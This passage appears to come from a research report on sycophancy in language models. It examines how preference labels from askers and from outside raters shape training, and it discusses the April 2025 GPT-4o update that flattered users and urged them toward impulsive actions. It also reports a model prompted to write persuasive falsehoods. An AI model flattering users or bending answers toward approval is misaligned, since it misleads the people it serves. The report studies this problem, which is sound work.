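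Reward models often learn from several of these designs at once. For Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, Meta combined its own helpfulness comparisons with safety comparisons and public datasets. The public data included HH-RLHF and more than a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of sites where readers vote on answers to other people's questions. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm to performance from adding public data and hoped it would help the model generalize. Because of this mix, nobody can attribute the sycophancy of Llama 2's chat models to author-coupled labels alone.

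### What newer pipelines leave out

Most of what outsiders know about these roles comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis surveyed six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) and scored each release on ten questions about its data and objectives. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama had detailed documentation. From GPT-4 on, OpenAI disclosed nothing further about how it hired raters or selected prompts for them.

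Other developers give only partial accounts. Anthropic reported for Claude 3 that several outside platforms manage workers who select preferred outputs and test and evaluate models. This does not show whether the workers rated answers to their own prompts. Google reported that human raters compared candidate responses for Gemini, and Alibaba reported that annotators ranked responses for Qwen 2. The reports released with Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025 do not explain whether or how the companies used human preference data.

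Meta's account also became vaguer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the process as similar to Llama 2's, which suggests that annotators still wrote their own prompts, but it also says that Meta refined the prompts and made them more complex as the model improved. Annotators could now edit the response they had chosen, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Anthropic had tried something similar with a small share of its workers. If the editor is also the asker, validation bias can enter the data more directly, because the asker can delete a correction they dislike and the edited response will rank highest.

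Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in disclosure besides commercial secrecy. Developers have turned their attention to reasoning and agents, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly use AI judges and other model-generated data. Lambert notes that in 2026 nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models.

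Open projects usually disclose more, but many have replaced people with AI judges. The 2023 datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4 as the rater. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which several language models labeled pairs using the guidelines written for human annotators. The models' version left out the passages about using language models and, for judges without web access, those about searching the web. Each judge also saw up to eight labeled examples. The judges labeled independently under human guidelines, so any rule that favors supportive answers would apply to them as well.

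The human checks on such labels generally involve outsiders too. *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data automatically, tested its AI labels on a sample of 300 prompts. Three PhD students compared the same answers and agreed with the AI judges around 80% of the time, and 90% in the best case. The students agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. This high agreement means that the AI judges choose much as outside raters would. Because the students had not written the prompts, it doesn't show how often an asker would have chosen differently.

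### Why developers choose each design

When the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, it is easy to collect judgments on the current model's answers. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's answers differ from those in the reward model's training data. They therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the chat model. Bai and colleagues also updated their models about once a week in the last phase of their project. In both projects, workers could judge a recent model's answers as soon as they had typed a message.

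Independent raters can also judge a new model's answers if the conversation is only one message long. A developer can store prompts and have each new model answer them. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, collecting most of its comparisons on answers from models it had already fine-tuned. Longer conversations are harder to reuse because the asker's later messages reply to answers that a new model may not give.

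For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues avoided using ChatGPT's text by keeping the user's messages, having new models rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, and asking annotators to judge only the last reply. This made the conversations less realistic, because the users had been responding to ChatGPT's original replies. Suppose ChatGPT corrected the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, the user wrote "I don't think that's right," and the rewritten reply endorses the myth. The user now appears to be rejecting the myth. An annotator looking for agreement with the user would misjudge which answer agrees, and so would a researcher who later measured it.

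Having the same person write prompts and rate answers is often cheaper because the developer doesn't have to buy prompts separately. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data arriving over roughly six weeks and more of the early batches being discarded. In HH-RLHF, a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. By contrast, HelpSteer3-Preference combines three judgments per item, so its 40,476 items required at least 121,000 judgments. The same number of single judgments would have covered three times as many pairs.

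Quality is easier to check when the raters did not write the prompts. Researchers often label a small set of items carefully, mix them into every rater's work and see who agrees with their labels. Bai and colleagues could not easily do this because each worker was having a different conversation with a model that kept changing. With a fixed list of prompts and answers, a developer can give the same item to several people with little extra effort beyond paying them. A project in which the same person asks and rates could send a sample of finished comparisons to outsiders, but a disagreement might mean only that the asker knew something the outsider did not.

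Privacy is a reason to avoid real users' prompts or to restrict which ones outsiders see. Ouyang and colleagues took customer prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that it could use their data for training. They left out data from customers who had built the models into products, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Wang and colleagues also removed prompts with personal information from HelpSteer3-Preference. Paying annotators to write prompts avoids exposing customers, although the Community Alignment researchers still asked annotators not to identify themselves.

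These precautions probably reduce the number of prompts in which people describe their own lives in detail. A user who asks whether they were right to cut off a sibling may have to name people, places and events for the question to make sense. A flattering answer is also most tempting for such prompts, so a dataset that protects its users well may contain few examples of the situations where sycophancy could harm them most.

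When developers use outside raters, the main thing they lose is the asker's knowledge of what the answer is for, such as why the asker wants brain exercises. A developer could recover some of this knowledge by having askers add a sentence about their purpose, such as "For a character in a comedy", and showing it to the rater. But some askers would write that they hope to hear their plan is sound, and a courteous rater might then choose the answer that tells them so.

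## What people reward when they rate answers to their own questions

People who ask an AI a question hoping to hear that they were right tend to rate it higher when it tells them so. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the main evidence. In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, an AI either endorsed or criticized what the user had done in a conflict with someone else.

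### Imagined and real conflicts

In two of the experiments, participants read a vignette and imagined themselves as the person in it. The researchers adapted the vignettes from four posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged against all four writers, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Each participant read and rated one reply, which sided with either the writer or the forum users.

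In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give these instructions in a preprint with the same title.

Participants rated the agreeing AI 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the first vignette experiment and the live chat, they also trusted it 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The table shows the differences in rating points. Participants rated quality and return use from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7.

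| Experiment | Participants | Whose conflict | Quality | Trust in its competence | Trust in its morals | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vignette | 804 | Imagined | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Second vignette | 801 | Imagined | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Live chat | 800 | Their own | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

Only the people in the live chat rated answers to their own questions. The vignette participants were outsiders who imagined being the asker, much like the contractors whom OpenAI told to consider which output they would rather receive. The vignette participants favored agreement at least as much as the people with real conflicts did, so asking outsiders to imagine being the asker may preserve the bias that a developer hoped to remove. The comparison is loose, however, because a single reply to a prepared story differs in many ways from a long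 chat. None of the experiments had ordinary outside raters score the same replies, so the results do not show how much of the preference comes from being the asker.

It is also unclear how much of the preference in the live chat was validation bias. Nobody judged who had been right in those disputes, whereas the forum's verdict gives some reason to call agreement inappropriate in the vignettes. The researchers looked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes disputes, and the critical model condemned the user's conduct whatever the user had done. Some users had presumably behaved well, and a reply that condemned them deserved a low rating. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

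Each participant saw only one kind of AI, whereas preference data usually records a choice between two answers, so the ratings can only be roughly converted into preferences. The confidence interval for quality ratings in the live chat implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the agreeing model would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. In the earlier worked example, a similar win rate raised a model's agreement rate from 40% to 58%. Direct choices might differ, since someone who sees both replies could notice that one ignores the other person's side of the story.

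The AI's replies also changed how right the raters thought they were. After the live chat, users of the agreeing model rated themselves about one point higher on a 7-point scale than users of the critical model did. In a dataset where askers rate several answers in a row, an early flattering answer could make them surer of their position and harsher on later corrections.

Users may not recognize this flattery, and a conscientious rater who mistakes it for impartial judgment has no reason to mark it down. Stanford's news summary, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, says participants reported the agreeing and critical AIs to be objective at the same rate, but the evidence for this is thin. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. It found such remarks in 7% of reflections on the agreeing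 model and 8% of those on the critical one. More than nine in ten participants did not raise the matter, and the researchers describe the analysis as limited and exploratory. In the second vignette experiment, though, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

### Ratings of a more critical assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared an ordinary assistant with more critical and more flattering ones. Two hundred people discussed three policy proposals, such as making a four-day workweek standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly.

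People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they gave it an average of 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against the baseline's 4.26.

In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the most flattering version. Participants therefore gave lower ratings to behavior that leads to more accurate answers elsewhere, but they weren't knowingly choosing a false answer over a true one, because the policy questions they discussed had no right answer.

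Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time, depending on the test. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study, the agreeing model also endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. So in both studies, people gave lower ratings to an AI that was more critical than the ones they would normally encounter. If their choices between answers follow the same pattern, first-party labels may do more to stop a model from becoming critical than to make an agreeable model more flattering.

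The objective version may have lost points for its tone, because its instructions changed both its tone and how often it agreed, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. The first vignette experiment by Cheng and colleagues separated them by rewriting each reply in the voice of a close friend. The friendlier wording had no significant effect on ratings of quality, and people still preferred agreement. This suggests that the verdict matters more than the tone, though a chatty greeting is different from tactful criticism.

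An AI does not automatically get higher ratings for being willing to criticize, either. In a second experiment from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly flattering one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

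### Disagreement that appeals to the asker's values

People do not always prefer the answer that backs their own decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. For each one, participants saw replies from three AI advisors side by side and chose which advisor they would want to ask.

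One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. The researchers assumed that someone who valued kindness above achievement would favor going to the party. One advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. Another recommended it because attending would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

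In 40% of choices, participants picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other decision. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Choosing at random among the three would give 33% each, so the preference is modest, but the difference between 40% and 31% is statistically reliable.

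The result does not fit neatly with the other two studies, because these participants had little to defend. The researchers supplied the dilemmas and inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so participants had not committed to a decision and lost nothing when an advisor recommended the alternative. The favorite advisor may also have flattered them. Telling a kind person that staying home to work is an act of friendship lets them do the self-interested thing and still feel kind. The preference was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, which would fit this explanation, but Park and colleagues did not test it.

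The preference also weakened when participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would write. Compared with their earlier choices, they shifted 13 percentage points away from the advisor that shared only their values and toward the one that also matched their decision.

For preference data, the study suggests that the wording of a correction could affect how the asker rates it. A correction of the ten percent myth could start from the asker's wish to keep their mind sharp and explain why sleep and spaced practice help with that more than brain exercises do. A dataset may exaggerate how much askers dislike being corrected if its corrections are blunt and its agreeing answers appeal to what the asker cares about.

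### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare company account of what happened when users' approval became part of training. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

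The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the balance between signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the model's total reward is a weighted average of two signals, with weight w on user feedback. The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers is then

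total gap = (1 − w) × primary gap + w × feedback gap

As an invented example, if the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 points higher than agreement and user feedback scores agreement 1.5 points higher than corrections, corrections lead by 0.1 points overall when user feedback has 20% of the weight. Agreement leads by 0.1 points when user feedback has 30%, and the two tie at 25%. OpenAI did not give the real weights, and it uses many signals, but the example shows how changes that look harmless separately could together make agreement score higher.

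OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage, people seemed to like it. OpenAI therefore used askers' approval both to train the model and to test it. If users reward agreement, such a test will tend to pass a model that has learned to agree too much.

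Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company went ahead because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The expert testers were chatting with the model themselves, so they too were judging answers to their own prompts. Their unease was therefore not a case of outsiders noticing what askers had missed. They differed from ordinary users in their experience and in knowing the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. They probably also had less at stake in the answers than someone asking about a breakup. Any of these differences could explain their unease.

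The episode also does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, said that several changes may each have contributed, and published no test of removing them one at a time. Its statement that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" is still informative, because OpenAI can examine more ratings than any outside researcher can.

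OpenAI's remedies mostly concerned testing and release, and it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an opt-in trial phase in which users could give direct feedback.

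### Reactions in live conversations

A developer can also collect first-party labels without asking for ratings, by looking at what users write after a response. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned public ChatGPT conversations from WildChat into 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4 first searched nearly 149,000 conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, praise or agreement with an explanation, and signs of dissatisfaction, such as requests for a revision or complaints about errors. It found one or the other in about 13% of them.

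GPT-4 then summarized what the user seemed to want. In one version of the dataset, the answer the user had complained about became the rejected answer, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer to fit the user's wishes.

This works well when the complaint is justified, as many are, such as when code crashes or an answer ignores a word limit. But suppose ChatGPT corrects the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, and the user replies that the correction is wrong. The classifier was told to judge satisfaction solely from the user's message, so it could record the correction as a factual error. The correction would then become the rejected answer, and GPT-4 would write the preferred one with the user's objection in mind. GPT-4 might still refuse to endorse the myth, but the procedure doesn't separately check whether the user was right. Shi and colleagues added an instruction that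 the new answers should be safe, but this would not catch a harmless falsehood.

Complaints also give a lopsided sample of how users react. The researchers found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger imbalance in a bigger release of WildChat, where about 27% of user messages tried a request again with some feedback and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

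This imbalance matters because believers rarely complain that an answer agreed with them. Suppose 1,000 people who believe the myth ask for brain exercises, and half get the exercises while half get a correction. In the first group, 2% complain that the exercises are too vague. In the second, 20% complain because they don't accept the correction. The dataset gains 100 pairs in which a correction loses and 10 in which one set of exercises loses to a better one. If the rewritten answers give users what they asked for, every pair that compares a correction with an agreeing answer favors agreement, even though four in five of the people who received a correction didn't complain.

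A user's reaction thus combines how good the answer was with how welcome it was. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make this unusually explicit. Their method needs no preference pairs. For each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, it compares the probability that the model would have written the token with and without knowing the user's next message:

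learning signal = ln[P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation)]

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The model would be less likely to write the extra words if it knew about the complaint, so those words get a negative signal.

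The researchers show that, under idealized assumptions, this method maximizes the user's hidden reward function. If the user values being told they are right, training will favor that along with everything else they value. The result would also depend on how easily the model backs down. When a user objects to a correction of something they believe, a model that tends to back down would assign the correction a lower probability, and training would make it less likely to offer the correction in the first place. A model that rarely backs down would learn little from the same objection.

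Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this problem. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 62.5% to 63.3% after training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. But the test's questions don't include a user's opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, all four versions of the assistant scored between 53% and 55% on MMLU-Pro, including the one whose accuracy fell to 9% under pressure.

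Researchers disagree about how useful these reactions are overall. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is valuable and that AI judges often fail to detect the improvement. The researchers planted errors in good answers and had models revise the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it, while a larger model fixed 96% with it and 86% without it.

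In that experiment, every complaint was correct by design. Jin and colleagues similarly tested their method on mathematics with simulated users who pointed out real mistakes. Both experiments show that a model can learn from justified complaints, but not what it learns from mistaken ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested real complaints, and the small model resolved 53% of them with the feedback and 26% without it. In this test, resolving a complaint meant doing what the user had asked for, so giving in to a mistaken objection could count as a success.

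Developers can filter reactions before training on them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question, and only 48% passed. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful, but it isn't a reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. Jin and colleagues had the model revise answers in response to feedback and discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original. But that reward model also saw a summary of the user's preferences, so it might give higher scores to what the user wanted to hear.

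*Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a filter that would keep politeness from counting as approval. A language model first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging and silence. Only clear verdicts receive a score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. But a believer who replies "No, that's wrong, we only use ten percent" has given a clear verdict, and the answer that corrected them would probably score 0.

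## What changes when an outside rater judges the answer

An outside rater should be more likely than the asker to prefer an answer that corrects the asker, but lacks information that only the asker has. Researchers have studied the possible gain and the likely loss separately, on different material, so we can't subtract one from the other to find the net effect.

### Mixed pairs judged by people who did not ask

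The best evidence on the gain comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and a podcast that debunks health fads. They generated the rest with GPT-4, and one of the researchers checked these using GPT-4 and a web search. In each prompt, a user says they think the misconception is true and asks what the model thinks.

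The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 gave each one of being true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The ten percent myth is at level three. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so only about the top two levels contain claims it gave a chance of 1% or more.

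A language model wrote both answers in each pair. For the agreeing answer, the researchers told it to deceive people with subtle, persuasive arguments, drew 4,096 samples and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. In one such answer, the model claimed that the sun only looks white in NASA's photographs because the cameras have special filters. For the correcting answer, the researchers told the model to write a paragraph refuting the belief, and they describe no similar selection, so the comparison favored the agreeing answer.

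Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They read the prompt and both answers, then chose the better answer. The researchers told them not to check facts elsewhere. None of the crowdworkers was the user in the prompt, since the researchers had written the prompts from a template. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues concluded that sycophancy may be difficult to eliminate using only feedback from non-experts.

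This limits what separating the two roles can achieve by itself. These raters had no stake in the question, and some still picked the falsehood. A developer who replaced askers with similar crowdworkers and changed nothing else should expect some such errors to remain. The pattern across levels suggests that the main cause was a lack of knowledge, because courtesy toward the asker should matter about as much for a climate hoax as for the color of the sun. However, a rater who is unsure of the facts may choose the kinder answer. Prompts in which the user states no belief would have helped to distinguish the two causes.

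The experiment does not measure how much error remains in ordinary preference data. Few chat models write lies as polished as these, and raters who can look things up should do better. But every correction people saw in the experiment came with an explanation. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model compare the persuasive falsehoods with bare corrections such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the falsehoods higher 95% of the time. Against full corrections, it scored the falsehoods higher 45% of the time at the hardest level.

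Occasional errors by outside raters also don't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, weak optimization increases agreement only on prompts where the average log-odds favor agreement, and these are probably the hardest prompts.

Sharma and colleagues suggest collecting more people's preferences for each pair. This would help on prompts where most raters pick the correction and hurt on prompts where most pick the falsehood, because a majority vote exaggerates the raters' leaning.

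Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to be more reliable, but the experiment can't show how much using them helped, because no believers rated the same pairs. Their regression on HH-RLHF, where the raters had written the prompts, used different questions and answers, so it can't substitute for ratings from believers. Those ratings would not be hard to collect. Researchers could ask crowdworkers beforehand which of the 266 claims they think are true, then have believers and non-believers rate the same pairs. If some of the believers first put the claim to the model in their own words, the experiment would also show whether asking the question makes any difference beyond holding the belief.

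### Outsiders who have read the whole conversation

To measure the loss, researchers need the asker and an outsider to judge the same material. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Over 45 days, 51 people, nearly all university students or staff aged 18 to 35, took their own questions to a chat service. The "assistant" was another person with access to search engines. After each conversation, users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, later read and rated finished conversations. They were told to put themselves in the user's place as far as possible.

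The median of the three outside grades matched the user's grade in 33% of conversations. When the researchers merged the top two grades, "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", the match rose to 62%, so many of the mismatches were between those two grades. For preference data, the order of the conversations matters more than their grades. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the outside raters put them in the same order as the user 71% to 79% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the grades.

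The outsiders then reconsidered their grades, saw one another's, and met to discuss the cases where they still differed. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from −0.13 to 0.96. Their agreement with the users about which conversation was better did not improve, and ended between 71% and 73%. A dataset's raters can therefore agree very closely with one another, as those for HelpSteer3-Preference do, and still misjudge what the askers wanted.

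In the largest disagreements in this study, users usually gave lower grades than outsiders did. The researchers examined 33 conversations in which the grades were at least two points apart, and the user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. Eight of these users found the replies too short, three found them too long, and eight gave no reason. Others complained that replies were slow, one-sided, out of date or aggressive in tone. The outsiders missed these problems even though they had read every word.

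Most of these users were looking for information, and the researchers did not record whether a reply agreed with the user, so the study provides little evidence about validation bias. It shows that askers and outsiders differ a good deal for reasons unrelated to flattery, such as patience with long answers. A developer who finds that the two groups chose differently can't assume that vanity explains the askers' choices.

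A more recent study used actual chatbots and found a wider gap. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between crowdworkers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. The workers described an emotional experience of their own in half of the conversations and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the other half. Afterward, they rated the conversation on five-point scales, including how much they liked it. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders answered the same questions, again told to judge as if they were the user.

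The correlation between the user's preference and the outsiders' average was 0.35 for the assigned topics and 0.14 for the emotional experiences, where it was not statistically significant. Users and outsiders also differed on whether the chatbot talked like the user. Users who felt it did tended to like the conversation much more, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings, but the outsiders' judgments of similarity were unrelated to the users'. In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally and the chatbot casually, and the user gradually became less formal. The outsiders rated the styles as similar, but the user did not. The researchers suggest that the user noticed having to adapt, while the outsiders noticed that the two styles had ended up alike.

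Some of this gap may be noise. The outsiders agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) below 0.25 on every question, and unreliable ratings lower any correlation. Under standard assumptions, the average of three raters with an alpha of 0.25 cannot correlate with anything above about 0.71, and with an alpha of 0.05 the limit is about 0.37. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect too few outsiders per conversation. A developer could fix that by paying for more, but this would not help if they all lacked the same information.

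The question outsiders are asked may also matter. In the conversations on assigned topics, users' preferences correlated more strongly with outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency (0.47) than with outsiders' own preference ratings (0.35). With only 46 conversations, the difference could be chance, but it would make sense, because outsiders can see consistency in a transcript but not how much the user enjoyed the conversation.

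### Reading the person from the text

OpenAI told its contractors to infer what the writer of a prompt, a stranger to them, intended from a few lines of text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They had 123 social media users in the United States submit 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed, or that it was neutral. Six outsiders then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these.

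For each emotion, the researchers compared the outsiders' majority label with the author's, using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. The outsiders did very well when an author used words such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly when a post had no such cues. One author introduced a pet dove in a post with a smiley face and marked it as expressing love, excitement and optimism, and few strangers would have guessed all three.

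Outsiders who resembled the author were slightly better at identifying the author's emotions. Their average F1 score, which combines how many of the author's emotions a rater found with how many of the rater's guesses were right, was 0.32, against 0.28 for the others. A developer choosing outside raters therefore faces a trade-off, because people who resemble the askers understand them a little better but are also more likely to share their misconceptions.

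Emotions in a post differ from preferences between answers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have labeled their own posts carelessly. Still, a rater has to make a similar guess when someone writes about a breakup without saying whether they want comfort or advice. The results for posts with clear cues suggest that an outside rater loses much less accuracy when the asker says what they want.

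### Feeling helped and being helped

Askers can try the answer, which gives them evidence that outside raters usually lack, but their impression of whether it helped can be wrong. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for measuring how people and language models work together. The four models it tested were from the GPT-3 era, so which of them did best is now only of historical interest. But the gap it found between how users felt and how well they did may persist with newer models.

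In one task, 350 people spent half an hour on a crossword with help from one of the four models. On all five puzzles, users rated a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions as the most helpful. They also got the most letters right with it on average across the puzzles, 63% compared with 47 to 56% for the other models. But the improvement was statistically significant on only one puzzle, and on another its users did significantly worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model gave fluent, confident misinformation, which users mistook for help.

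Someone doing a crossword can notice some bad answers because the letters have to fit. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound gets no such check until much later. Someone who asks for exercises to wake up the idle ninety percent of their brain may feel sharper after a week and credit the answer, but that experience wouldn't show them that the ninety percent was never idle.

In another HALIE task, askers and outsiders seemed to disagree, but the askers were rating helpfulness and the outsiders were rating accuracy, so both could be right. Thirty-nine people edited summaries that the models had written, and 18 outsiders rated the original summaries for a sample of the documents. The editors found the instruction-tuned GPT-3 more helpful than a smaller model, by 4.20 points to 3.40 on a five-point scale. The outsiders judged 89% of the smaller model's summaries consistent with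 the document, compared with 65% of the larger model's. The smaller model mostly copied long stretches of the document, which keeps a summary consistent but leaves an editor with more work. In a similar task with metaphors, users and outsiders also favored different models, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

### How well askers agree with themselves

How consistently askers repeat their own choices is a baseline for judging how well outside raters match them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides one of the few measurements of this consistency. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times,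 or 68%.

A simple model helps to interpret this figure. Suppose a person has a stable preference between two answers, and each time they choose, the choice reflects that preference with probability q. Two choices agree if both reflect it or both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 68% gives q = 0.8. An outsider who knew the asker's real preference perfectly would match any given choice the asker made 80% of the time, or 68% of the time if the outsider were as erratic as the asker.

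| First choice | Same answer preferred three days later | Agreement | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The 68% figure is a rough estimate. With 75 comparisons from ten people, the true agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower. Participants could also call the two answers about the same, and a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to agree. Even so, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who had written the prompts looks much less poor when compared with 68% instead of 100%. The two figures come from different questions and different people, so we can't attribute the five-point difference to the researchers being outsiders.

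*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also compares the same participants' preferences with the choices of an outside judge, a language model that was given the question, both answers and the relevant facts about the participant. The judge predicted 59.6% of the clear preferences. Even with those facts, it overestimated how much participants wanted personalization, choosing the personalized answer considerably more often than they did. When the models that wrote the answers had ordinary instructions about using the stored facts, participants preferred the personalized answer in 39% of comparisons and the other in 42%.

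Inconsistency is a much smaller problem for training than bias. If askers choose erratically but without bias, the log-odds of their choices move toward zero and a developer needs more labels. If askers consistently favor agreement, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference. A repeat test cannot detect this bias, because a believer who picks the brain exercises both times is consistent.

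### Separating the asker from the expert

In most of these comparisons, the asker differs from the outsider in more than one way. Researchers who evaluate search engines had this problem long before chatbots, because they need people to judge whether a document is relevant to a query and the person who wrote the query is often unavailable. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, addressed it by using three kinds of judge: gold judges, who had written the search topics and were experts in the task; silver judges, who were experts but had not written the topics; and bronze judges, who were neither experts nor authors.

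Gold and silver judges are both experts, but only gold judges asked the question, so comparing the two shows the effect of having someone other than the asker judge the answer. Bronze judges are neither askers nor experts, so comparing them with silver judges shows the effect of removing expertise too. Preference datasets have rarely allowed these comparisons.

Bailey and colleagues found low agreement among the three groups and a small but consistent effect on which search engines ranked higher. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), new judges relabeled a test collection from 2019. Agreement was again low, but the rankings of the search systems stayed fairly stable. The paper also points to a likely source of disagreement in modern collections, which may contain only the bare query, leaving judges to imagine the rest. Older collections often included a description of what the searcher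 was looking for.

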